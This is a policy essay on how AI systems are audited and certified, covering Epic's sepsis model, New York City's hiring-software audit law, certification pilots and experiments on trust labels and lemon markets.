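Amsterdam kept measuring its welfare model after the model began to screen real applications, and so discovered that it had failed. Many organisations rely on tests done before release, often by the developer. Records of systems in use can show how well those test results hold in practice, and a few laws now require an independent check.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

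Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, but outside researchers who checked it got worse results than Epic had. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known of these checks in 2021.

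Such checks usually report the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from external evaluations of Epic's first model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), offers some likely reasons for the gap. The model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could appear accurate by detecting that suspicion, too late to help. Epic had also compared the model's scores with nonclinical labels instead of clinical signs of sepsis, and the model did not transfer well from one hospital to another. A developer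 can easily miss such faults when testing on its own records.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each health system can adjust to its own past patients. Two Epic employees told the researchers in a video meeting that this version had scored between 0.83 and 0.86 in internal tests. Wong and colleagues then checked the scores it produced during 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the health systems, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

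| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a sepsis patient higher | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The test confirmed Epic's figures this time, and the new version did better than the old one at all four systems. But a hospital that knew only those figures would have been badly prepared. Most flagged patients didn't have sepsis, even at MetroHealth, where the model ranked patients best, because sepsis was rare there. A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold would miss many more cases. The test also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises hospitals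 to disregard scores at that stage. If those patients are counted, the Michigan threshold caught only about 42% of sepsis cases (60% of the 70% included in the test).

Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to validate the model locally and to silence repeated alerts. Hospitals have been slow to act on the earlier criticism. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model, but more than 100 were still using the first.

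### New York's law on hiring software

American hospitals can skip local validation, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The city was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial systems like these. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The law is the closest thing to a natural experiment on mandatory audits, although there is no similar city without the law to compare with New York.

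An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = share of the group that the software selects ÷ share of the most-selected group that it selects

If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.5, although it might face a lawsuit under other laws.

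*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, describes the law's first months. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. The search and follow-up emails to employers turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city, 14 had published an audit.

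The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a program only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets the score overrule other conclusions, such as a manager's. Suppose two firms buy the same program for scoring CVs. One bases 40% of its decision on the score and 30% each on the interview and references, so it needs an audit. The other bases 35% on the score and 40% on the interview, so it doesn't. The second firm can decide this itself and doesn't have to tell anyone.

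When an employer has published no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the law, uses no such software or has decided that the law doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Nobody can calculate the compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers, and that number is unknown.

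Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. Fines under the law run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said many tools on the market score below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

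The audits are also hard to find, because the city keeps no central collection. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) gathered all 116 they knew to be public by early November 2024, and describe in *Auditing the Audits* extensive difficulties in locating them and extracting information. The Cornell students often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages. None of the reports in the Cornell study had enough explanation to help someone decide whether to apply.

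The city has had trouble enforcing the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of DCWP's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised DCWP's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, where DCWP had found one. A notice from the Comptroller, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, says that DCWP struggled to spot breaches when employers disclosed nothing.

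Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 had depended on complaints, but applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know exists. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has committed to most of the audit's recommendations. More inspections would help, but employers would still decide for themselves whether they need an audit. To address this, the city could require every employer that uses scoring software to register it and state how much weight the score carries, and then inspect a sample.

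DiNapoli's follow-up to a separate 2023 audit found that New York City still had no full inventory of the AI tools its agencies use (City & State, 2026).

### Attempts to certify real systems

A bias audit under Local Law 144 produces numbers but no pass-or-fail judgment. Certification requires an assessor to decide whether a system meets stated requirements, and several teams have tried such assessments on real systems.

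Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, applied Fraunhofer IAIS's *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) to the emotion recognition software in RIOT, an art installation whose film changes with the viewer's facial expression. They examined in detail two of the six dimensions of trustworthiness covered by the German catalogue, which is more than 160 pages long.

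The software's code was public and its lead developer answered questions, but the assessors could not establish which trained model the installation had used. They assumed it was the standard one and took its accuracy from the developers' published results. They concluded that the system could meet the reliability requirements with better documentation and robustness tests. It failed on fairness because the developers had not defined a fairness measure or the groups to compare.

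The catalogue covers documentation and never deals directly with code. Autischer and colleagues see this as an advantage for companies with trade secrets, since documentation alone might be enough for a certificate. But a company could also pass because of well-written documents about a system that no assessor had ever run.

A Swiss team working with the certification company CertX built a scheme that includes running tests (Frischknecht-Gruber et al., 2025, *AI Assessment in Practice*). They reviewed 95 technical methods, selected 50 to try out, and tested their methods on one model that classifies skin lesions and another that detects vehicles on construction sites. Their software repeats the tests whenever a developer changes the model or the data, so the assessor has results for the current version.

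The scheme had detailed requirements for reliability, transparency and human oversight, but did not yet cover fairness or privacy. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues point out that no measure of fairness is universally accepted. A skin-lesion model may be less accurate on dark skin, and certification under this version of the scheme would not have addressed that problem.

*Context-specific certification of AI systems* (Brogle et al., 2025) proposes third-party certification as a stopgap until legislation catches up. It draws on a pilot in the financial industry, apparently the one at ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta. The Standards Council of Canada describes the ATB pilot in its *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024). The accounting firm EY assessed the bank against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, and the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit, assessed a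 system that suggests topics for staff to discuss with customers.

EY and the bank found it hardest to establish whether their list of the bank's AI models was complete. Staff outside the usual technical teams may build their own models, and suppliers add AI to ordinary business software. If a system is missing from the list, an assessor can miss the one that does the most harm, even after examining all the others thoroughly. The bank also couldn't be sure that its suppliers developed their models responsibly, and suppliers don't always agree to the controls in the standard.

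The institute, with help from a testing company, scored written answers and supporting documents about the bank's own system and awarded it a provisional certificate. The Standards Council of Canada reports that the bank's score for reducing risk on a government questionnaire rose during the pilot. This is weak evidence of safer AI, because it comes from one company and measures what the company does about risk rather than whether customers were better off.

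*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), which draws on certification work at the Austrian testing company TÜV Austria, proposes a stricter approach in which an assessor defines the situations where people will use the system, sets a minimum performance based on the risk, and tests the finished model on independent random samples from those situations. Such testing would have exposed many of the first sepsis model's faults if the samples had come from each hospital. But TÜV Austria had not published its full catalogue when Autischer and colleagues wanted to use it, so outsiders could not check what its certificate required.

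### What makes an audit informative

An auditor who sees only documents can judge whether they are complete and consistent. Auditors who can run the system on cases they choose can measure its errors, and if they also have the training data, they can check whether it included those cases. In New York, neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely leave the auditor to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two audits of the same program could therefore differ considerably in depth.

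Auditors also need to be able to report unfavorable findings without losing income. ATB Financial was a member of the Responsible AI Institute, which certified its system and had helped it build up its responsible AI work, according to the institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*. These ties were reasonable in a pilot meant to improve the scheme, but they make the certificate less convincing. Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer still chooses and pays them.

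Researchers studying pollution control have found false data from companies and from the third-party auditors they hired. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. To reduce the risk of false reporting in AI audits, a regulator could pay auditors from a central fund financed by a levy on developers.

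An audit can only find failures within its scope. New York lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and the published reports omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups. The rule prevents misleading results from tiny samples, but it leaves people in the omitted groups without any evidence of how the program affects them. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same program, which gives larger samples but can hide a problem at one firm.

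An audit report needs a date and a version number because its findings go out of date, just as test results do. The health authority in the earlier example would learn most from an auditor it had not chosen, who tested the current version on recent local patients and stated what the audit left out.

### Degrees of assurance

Few audits will meet all these conditions, so some reformers want each audit to be graded for rigor. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of the most advanced AI developers, proposed such levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They range from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Grades would make it harder for a developer to present a brief document review as equivalent to months of testing.

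The British government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance concentrates on auditors. It identifies gaps in their skills and access to information, and aims to lay the groundwork for certifying them as professionals.

The main objections to audits are the cost and the shortage of qualified people, and the pilots give both some support. Autischer and colleagues found that the Fraunhofer catalogue was slow to work through and contained near-duplicate questions. The Standards Council of Canada reports that even companies with mature controls may need considerable effort to gather their evidence. The Responsible AI Institute carried out its part of the Canadian pilot without a formal auditor, and accountants' professional rules may hinder firms such as EY. In New York, some employers without a published audit may have been waiting for an auditor in what was then a new industry.

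If a law required the deepest audit of every developer, large companies could afford it, but small ones might leave the market, or auditors might rush the work. Audit levels allow a regulator to require more where more is at stake, for instance continuous checks for a model that millions use and a single audit for a scheduling tool. But somebody has to decide which level applies to each system, and New York's experience suggests that companies shouldn't make that decision.

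### What records of use can and cannot show

Records build up every day between occasional audits. They can reveal outcomes that no test before release could measure, such as how many patients with a low triage score later had a heart attack. They can also reveal drift, a gradual change in performance as patients, staff or data change. A health authority that plots missed cases each month may notice a decline before anyone complains. Records can sometimes show evasion too, for example if a firm lowered the official weight of its hiring score to 35% but its managers kept rejecting nearly everyone with a low score.

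Records are much poorer evidence of causes, particularly when people act on a system's output. Suppose a sepsis alert prompts a nurse to treat a patient early, and the patient never develops sepsis. The record shows a false alarm, although the alert may have prevented the illness. An alert can also help to create the case it seems to predict. Wong and colleagues counted a suspected infection when staff ordered certain laboratory cultures and gave antibiotics, and an alert could prompt both. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the four health systems began using the new model, but that does not rule out either effect, since the two could cancel out.

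Records also miss harm that nobody connects with the system. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues for independent certification based on real outcomes and compares AI with older industries. American aviation has mandatory incident reporting through the National Transportation Safety Board, and drug makers and regulators collect reports of side effects after a medicine goes on sale. The United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures. The volunteer-run AI Incident Database lacks both the authority and the coverage to fill the gap.

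The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. Organisations that use the systems must also monitor them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of fundamental rights. These duties begin in December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act. Papakonstantinou and colleagues consider coverage and enforcement less developed than in aviation and medicine, and note the lack of a mature central database.

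Reporting also works better in aviation because a plane crash is impossible to overlook and investigators can usually recover a recording of the flight. No law can reproduce those conditions in other fields. Side effects of medicines are harder to recognise, but a patient knows that he took a tablet, and a doctor who sees a rash can report it without being certain of the cause. An applicant rejected by a program, or a resident who never gets a home visit, may not know that a system was involved. The provider's duty to report begins only when somebody has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm.

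The health authority therefore can't treat a lack of incident reports as evidence of safety. It needs to look for harm itself, by matching triage scores with later hospital admissions and deaths, including those of people who never complained. It could test whether the tool caused a change by introducing it in the authority's three emergency departments at different times, in random order, and comparing the departments that have it with those still waiting. Three departments are too few for a firm answer, but several authorities that pooled their results could get one. They would have to agree on this before the tool went live everywhere, because afterwards no department without it would be left for comparison.

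## Certificates, labels and disclosures as signals of quality

An audit of a triage tool can guide other buyers only if they learn what the auditor found, and few will read the full report. A hospital manager is more likely to see a certificate in a sales brochure, and a patient choosing an app may see a badge next to its name. In the 1970s economists worked out when such signals help buyers tell good products from bad ones. Experiments on AI labels are much newer, and most measure whether a label raises trust rather than whether it helps people trust good systems more than bad ones.

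### When buyers can't tell good from bad

George Akerlof's 1970 article on the "market for lemons" explains how hidden faults can drive good products off the market. "Lemon" is American slang for a car with such faults. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a lemon but the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers a price that allows for the risk. The owner of a good car finds that price too low and keeps the car, so the cars still for sale are worse on average.

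Something similar could happen with triage tools. Suppose half of the tools on sale are sound. A sound tool is worth €100,000 to a hospital and costs its maker €70,000 to supply, while an unsound one is worth €20,000 and costs €10,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, €60,000. At that price, makers of sound tools would lose money, so they leave the market. Once hospitals notice that only unsound tools remain, the most they will pay falls to €20,000. Sound tools go unsold even though hospitals would pay up to €100,000 for a tool they knew to be sound, and its maker would accept as little as €70,000.

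Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply Akerlof's argument to AI. In their view, a company that pays for safety teams and thorough testing can't charge more for its product, because careless competitors use the same marketing language and buyers discount everybody's claims. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% expected companies with stronger responsible AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risks as good. The survey suggests that investors struggle to judge quality, but it doesn't establish that careful developers are leaving the market, as the argument predicts they will.

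If makers could prove the quality of their tools at no cost, buyers should be able to tell good tools from bad ones. The maker of the best tool would publish its results. Buyers would then assume that the other tools were worse, so the maker of the second-best would publish too, and so on until only the maker of the worst tool stayed silent. Economists call this unravelling. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* that unravelling is often incomplete in practice because sellers choose what to disclose, bury bad news or make the information hard to follow. An AI developer, for example, can publish only the benchmarks on which its model did well.

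Disclosing weaknesses can also harm a company. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that documenting a system's weaknesses gives regulators, litigants and competitors a guide to them, a risk that a company avoids by saying little. The New York employers who paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them may have reasoned the same way. Standard templates like those NIST has drafted make omissions easier to spot, but a voluntary template doesn't remove a company's reason for leaving things out.

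Governments can make disclosure compulsory, which has worked fairly well in other industries. In research reviewed by Erlei and colleagues, restaurants improved their practices when their hygiene grades became more visible, and customers moved to the ones with better grades. Public report cards on healthcare providers also influenced patients' choices, but some providers responded by becoming more selective about whom they treated. A developer that had to publish its triage tool's miss rate might likewise declare that the tool wasn't intended for patients who are hard to diagnose.

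### What makes a certificate informative

Michael Spence's 1973 article on job markets explains what a signal needs in order to work. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find studying easier. A degree can therefore signal ability even if the course taught nothing useful for the job, provided that it is worth the effort for able people and too much trouble for others. Applied to AI, a certificate separates sound systems from unsound ones when

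cost to the maker of a sound system < gain from the certificate < cost to the maker of an unsound system

Suppose a certificate lets a maker charge €40,000 more for a triage tool. The certifier tests each tool on recent patients from hospitals it chooses. The maker of a sound tool pays €15,000 to pass, while the maker of an unsound one would first have to spend €60,000 on repairs, so only the first maker applies. If the certifier merely reads documents, the second maker can hire a good technical writer and also pass for €15,000, so hospitals learn nothing from the certificate. Adding €30,000 to everyone's fee wouldn't help, because the certificate would then cost both makers more than it earned them.

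Real certifiers make mistakes, so a certificate can only change the odds that a system is sound. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(sound, given a certificate) = *s* × *a* / (*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*)

Here *s* is the share of all systems that are sound, *a* is the share of sound systems that get a certificate, and *b* is the share of unsound systems that get one. The table applies the rule to two certifiers that each assess the same 1,000 systems, half of them sound.

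| | Lax certifier | Strict certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sound systems certified | 450 of 500 (90%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| Unsound systems certified | 300 of 500 (60%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Chance that a certified system is sound | 450/750 = 60% | 450/500 = 90% |

The lax certificate raises the probability that the system is sound from 50% to only 60%, while the strict one raises it to 90%. The user sees the same badge in both cases and can't tell them apart without knowing how often each certifier passes unsound systems, which a badge doesn't normally show.

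The value of a certificate also depends on the share of systems on the market that are sound. If only 100 of 1,000 systems are sound, the strict certifier will pass 90 of them and 90 of the 900 unsound ones, so a certified system is as likely to be unsound as sound.

A missing certificate can be harder to interpret. If every maker applied to the strict certifier in the table, only 10% of the rejected systems would be sound. But if the scheme is new, perhaps only one maker in five has applied, regardless of whether its system is sound. Out of 1,000 systems, the certifier would then pass 90 sound and 10 unsound ones, leaving 410 sound systems among the 900 without a certificate. An uncertified system would have a 46% chance of being sound, only slightly below the 50% for systems in general.

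### Labels on products that nobody has used

Most label experiments ask people to judge an AI system from a description. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 about low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios. Labels significantly increased trust and willingness to use AI in both, more so when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label can ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about performance are harder to address. The patient with a triage app may have both worries, and the app's performance matters more to his health.

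*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments using scenarios in which an AI system did or didn't have a certification label. The first had a convenience sample of 128 participants, mostly living in Germany and on average 28 years old. Across the experiments, a simple label increased people's trust in the system and their intention to use it, mainly because they judged it more competent and reliable, and less because they felt an emotional bond with it. A label that listed principles of trustworthy AI had a stronger effect than a simple one, although it gave participants no further evidence of how the system performed.

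Seeing a labelled system also lowered people's trust in unlabelled ones. This gives companies a commercial reason to seek certification, which is good if the certificate is strict. But if few companies have applied, the drop in trust is mostly undeserved, as the 46% in the example suggests. A small developer with a sound product might lose customers because it couldn't afford the fee.

A label can also have several levels. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of smart fridges and voice assistants from invented brands. Some products carried a traffic-light label that used green, yellow or red to show how well the product met the European expert group's seven requirements. Participants rated their trust in each product, their acceptance of it and their intention to use it. They also estimated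 how much more they would pay for a product with a better label.

All four measures rose with the level on the label. Advertising slogans such as "Listens. Thinks things through" made no difference to trust, with or without a label. People who knew more about AI responded more strongly to the levels, trusting green products more and red ones less. The label was easy to understand, but participants had little else to go on, since the products didn't exist and Pfeuffer had assigned the colours at random. The study set no thresholds for the three levels because, in Pfeuffer's view, objective criteria for them don't yet exist. It therefore tested how people respond to a rating, and a way to rate products accurately still has to be worked out.

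Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow label. If labelling were voluntary, the maker of a red product could raise its rating to the yellow level by leaving the label off. Unravelling depends on buyers treating a missing label as a bad sign, and these participants didn't. Pfeuffer found the same pattern in an earlier study of labels for data security and privacy. A middling rating is reasonable for a product that nobody has assessed, but it also protects makers who know their product would do badly in an assessment. A law that required every maker to display the label would remove this advantage.

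### Who issues the badge

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems. Trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution that had issued the seal. This may explain part of the disagreement with the experiments in which labels raised trust, since a seal from an unknown body gives people little reason to change their minds. But some people may simply be more trusting of both institutions and AI.

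The participants most wanted somebody to verify the system, but the seal that would confirm this was what they understood least. *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, research by Thinks Strategy and Insight that the British government published, describes certification as a shortcut. Most of its participants would trust a certified product without further information, although they wanted the issuer to be independent and expert. People who use this shortcut depend entirely on the quality of the certifier's work, because they won't investigate for themselves.

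*Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes interviews that Sarah Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues held with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. The lay users took certification as a clear sign of trustworthiness, whereas the experts said its value depended on how rigorous the process was. Both groups preferred independent organisations or government agencies as certifiers. Only one lay user supported certification by private companies, and the experts worried about conflicts of interest.

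The two groups also disagreed about when certifiers should check a system again. The experts wanted a check after updates, while the lay users preferred an annual check. Checking after updates suits software better, because a developer that updates its system every month could release 11 unchecked versions between annual reviews.

To prevent fraud, the experts suggested technical safeguards such as cryptographic labels, while the lay users wanted strict laws and penalties. These measures would make badges harder to forge but would not help a buyer who relied on a genuine certificate from the lax certifier in the example.

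The experts also thought that certifiers of systems that help doctors make decisions, including triage tools, should assess the performance of the doctor and the AI together. A certificate based on the tool's accuracy alone could mislead a hospital, since accurate predictions didn't improve the average performance of the radiologists who read chest X-rays. Interviews with 30 people can't establish how common any of these opinions is, but the radiologist experiment supports this one.

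### What happens after people use the system

The good first impression a certificate makes may not last once people use the system. Magdalena Wischnewski and three colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. Some participants had a certified system and others an uncertified one, and either could be reliable or unreliable. RC Trust (2026), the German research centre behind the study, says the certificates raised expectations beyond what certification can guarantee. The figures here come from *Certified But Imperfect* by OwnYourAI, a consultancy that sells advice on AI certification, so they warrant some caution.

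Before anyone had used the system, average trust was 3.53 with a certificate and 3.19 without one. Participants also expected to be slightly less vigilant with a certified system (3.67 versus 3.87). They had not yet seen how reliable it was, so people with an unreliable system could not tell that they were relaxing too much.

After people had used the system, reliability influenced both their trust and their vigilance most strongly, and the certificate no longer affected either directly. When the system performed badly, the certificate still lowered trust indirectly, because people had expected more of a certified system and were more disappointed by its failures. A certificate could therefore attract customers to a poor product at first but later reduce their trust in its maker.

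The certificate also helped people follow correct advice more often, especially from the unreliable system. This is useful because users who have seen a system fail may start to reject its good answers too. But appropriate reliance also requires people to reject wrong advice, and OwnYourAI doesn't report whether the certificate helped with that. The same gain would appear if the certificate only made people slightly more willing to follow any advice.

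People corrected their trust through experience here because they could find out how well the system worked. The triage nurse and the patient at home rarely can, so if a certificate misleads them, they will probably stay misled.

### Choosing from a market with bad systems in it

The clearest test of whether information helps people choose better comes from Erlei and colleagues, who built a small market for AI systems. Each of their 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether skin images showed signs of cancer, whether to approve loan applications and whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or pick one of ten simulated AI systems to answer for them. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents, and participants found out after each round whether the answer was right.

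Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons only 15%. The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were lemons (three, six or nine) and what participants could see:

- **No disclosure.** Participants saw only the systems' names.
- **Partial disclosure.** They also saw each system's accuracy score. All good systems had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons, which had done well in tests and performed badly in use.
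- **Full disclosure.** They also saw the quality of the data behind each system, which exposed the remaining lemons. The researchers tried this only in the market with nine lemons, with 30 people.

The first two rows of the table follow from this set-up, and the last two give participants' behaviour and results.

| | 3 lemons in 10 | 6 lemons in 10 | 9 lemons in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a randomly chosen system is right | 68% | 45% | 23% |
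| Chance that a system with a high score is right | 81% | 65% | 34% |
| Decisions given to an AI, with no or partial disclosure | 60% | 48% | 33% |
| Coins gained from partial disclosure, per ten decisions | 36.4 | 23.8 | 8.0 (could be chance) |

Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to answer about 55% of questions correctly on their own. With six lemons in the market, people could therefore expect to do worse with a randomly chosen system than on their own, but better with a high-scoring one. The scores raised participants' accuracy by about 10 percentage points when there were three lemons, and by slightly less when there were six.

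With nine lemons, a high score was no longer a good reason to use a system, because three of the four systems that had one were lemons. The best policy was to ignore the AI systems, yet participants in this market still handed over a third of their decisions to them. This matches the Bayes example, with an accuracy score in place of a certificate. A signal that works well when lemons are rare can mislead people when they are common, unless people know how common they are and adjust for it. Without disclosure, participants overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of feedback did little to correct their estimates.

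Partial disclosure didn't change how often people used AI, but they gained because they chose better systems when they did use it. This is closer to calibrated trust than a general rise in trust after seeing a label. People also had money at stake in their choices.

The experiment's market was simpler than a real one, with fixed prices and simulated sellers, so it couldn't test whether good makers would leave or bad ones would find ways to improve their scores. The lemons were also unusually bad. They got yes-or-no questions right only 15% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, and real systems with hidden faults tend to be harder to spot.

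### Why full information wasn't enough

Full disclosure let people identify the one good system among the ten, and they earned about 91 more coins per ten decisions than people who saw only names. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to it. If they had delegated every decision to it, they would have earned 147 more coins on average over the 30 rounds. That loss implies that they were right only about half the time on the decisions they made themselves, which is no better than chance.

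Erlei and colleagues suggest several reasons. People may overestimate their own judgement, want to stay in control or still distrust AI after seeing the facts. They may also be averse to risk, but overall, participants' stated willingness to take risks didn't explain how often they delegated. People who were more familiar with a task delegated less, which is consistent with confidence in their own judgement. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these reasons, so the question remains open.

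The market may also have contributed. People who could see nine bad systems on the screen might reasonably have doubted the tenth. They also had to hand over a decision before seeing the system's answer, so they could not check it first. A nurse who sees a triage score can compare it with the patient, which might make her more willing to use a good tool but also more likely to follow a bad one.

More delegation wouldn't always be better outside the experiment. Participants lost a few pence for a wrong answer, and nobody held them responsible for it. A nurse who lets a program decide remains accountable for the patient, so she may value her own involvement. The experiment does show that publishing accurate information isn't enough to make people rely on a good system as much as its accuracy would justify.

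### Certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose a different kind of certificate, based on what happens to people after an organisation starts using a system. An independent body would look for benefits as well as harms. For the triage tool, it might check whether more people with heart attacks got treatment in time. The team scored ten existing instruments, including the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and found that none required evidence of benefit. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, scored well for giving buyers a signal they could recognise. The team based these scores on its own reading of published documents.

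The new certificate would have to meet five requirements:

- It produces standardised results, so that buyers can compare systems.
- It covers systems in use, including the people and organisations around them.
- It measures benefits alongside risks.
- The certifier has no conflict of interest with the AI industry.
- Buyers, regulators and investors can understand the result and act on it.

Certification with several levels would reward stronger evidence. One model is LEED, a rating system for green buildings, which has four levels and lets a building earn credit in some areas without doing well in all of them. Another is the ranking of evidence in medicine, which runs from expert opinion up to randomised trials and reviews of them.

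By Spence's test, certifying outcomes is clearly better than certifying documents. Any maker can pay for good documents, but the maker of an unsound triage tool would find it hard to fake patient survival in hospitals that someone else chose, so fewer unsound systems should pass. The certifier would still need a comparison group to show that the tool caused any improvement.

The lowest level would separate good makers from bad ones less well, because it would rely on test results, monitoring logs and other records that many responsible developers already keep. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite this use of existing records in reply to those who think the scheme is impractical, and it would certainly keep costs down. But careless developers can keep such records too, so the lowest level might cost them little as well. If most people look only at the word "certified", as the British research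 suggests, a product at the lowest level could gain nearly as much trust as one at the highest. Showing the level in colour might reduce this problem, since Pfeuffer's participants clearly distinguished green from yellow and red.

Partial credit has a related weakness. A building with average insulation and excellent plumbing may still deserve a good rating, but clear explanations of a triage tool's scores can't make up for missed heart attacks. The proposal includes a minimum standard for risk, which for triage would have to set a maximum miss rate for each group of patients.

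A hospital that sees an outcome certificate may expect the same benefit for its own patients, but good outcomes in one place may not carry over to another. For example, the alert threshold that suited one American health system would have missed many sepsis cases at another. If a certified tool did badly at a new hospital, staff might lose more trust in it than if it had never been certified. The certificate should therefore state which hospitals and patients it covers. A new product would have no outcomes to certify, so hospitals would still need tests before release and a supervised trial.

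Some critics argue for legislation instead of certification, because it has democratic authority and can compel companies to comply. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that legislation sets a minimum and often arrives late, and that certification can operate in the meantime. They cite SOC 2, an auditing standard for data security that spread because corporate customers began to demand it from suppliers. Demand from organisations is probably the more promising route for AI certification as well, because a hospital's purchasing department can ask a certifier how it tested a tool and how many applicants failed, whereas a patient sees only a badge. The experiments described here provide little evidence about such buyers, because the participants were members of the public.

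Demand for certificates could also make them less reliable. If an unlabelled product loses trust, as de Almeida and colleagues found, makers of weak products will look for the certifier that is easiest to satisfy. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want periodic reviews of whether certifiers reach consistent decisions. A regulator could also secretly submit triage tools with known faults. If a certifier rejected all 30 of 30 such tools, the 3/*n* rule for clean trials would give an upper bound of about 10% on its rate of wrongful passes, the rate of the strict certifier in the example. The regulator could publish the result so that hospitals would know whether a certificate came from a strict certifier.

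Even a strict certificate can help only someone who has a choice. *AI Labels*, the Lamarr Institute's report on interviews about labelling, lists users, managers, customers, experts and developers as people who can find labels useful. The resident on the health authority's ranked list is none of these. The authority chooses the tool, so a certificate protects her only if the authority insists on one that covers ranking residents for home visits. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would also let affected communities help define what counts as a benefit. The authority might count the visits it made, while residents might care more about how many people needed a visit and never got one.

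## Surveys of public and professional trust

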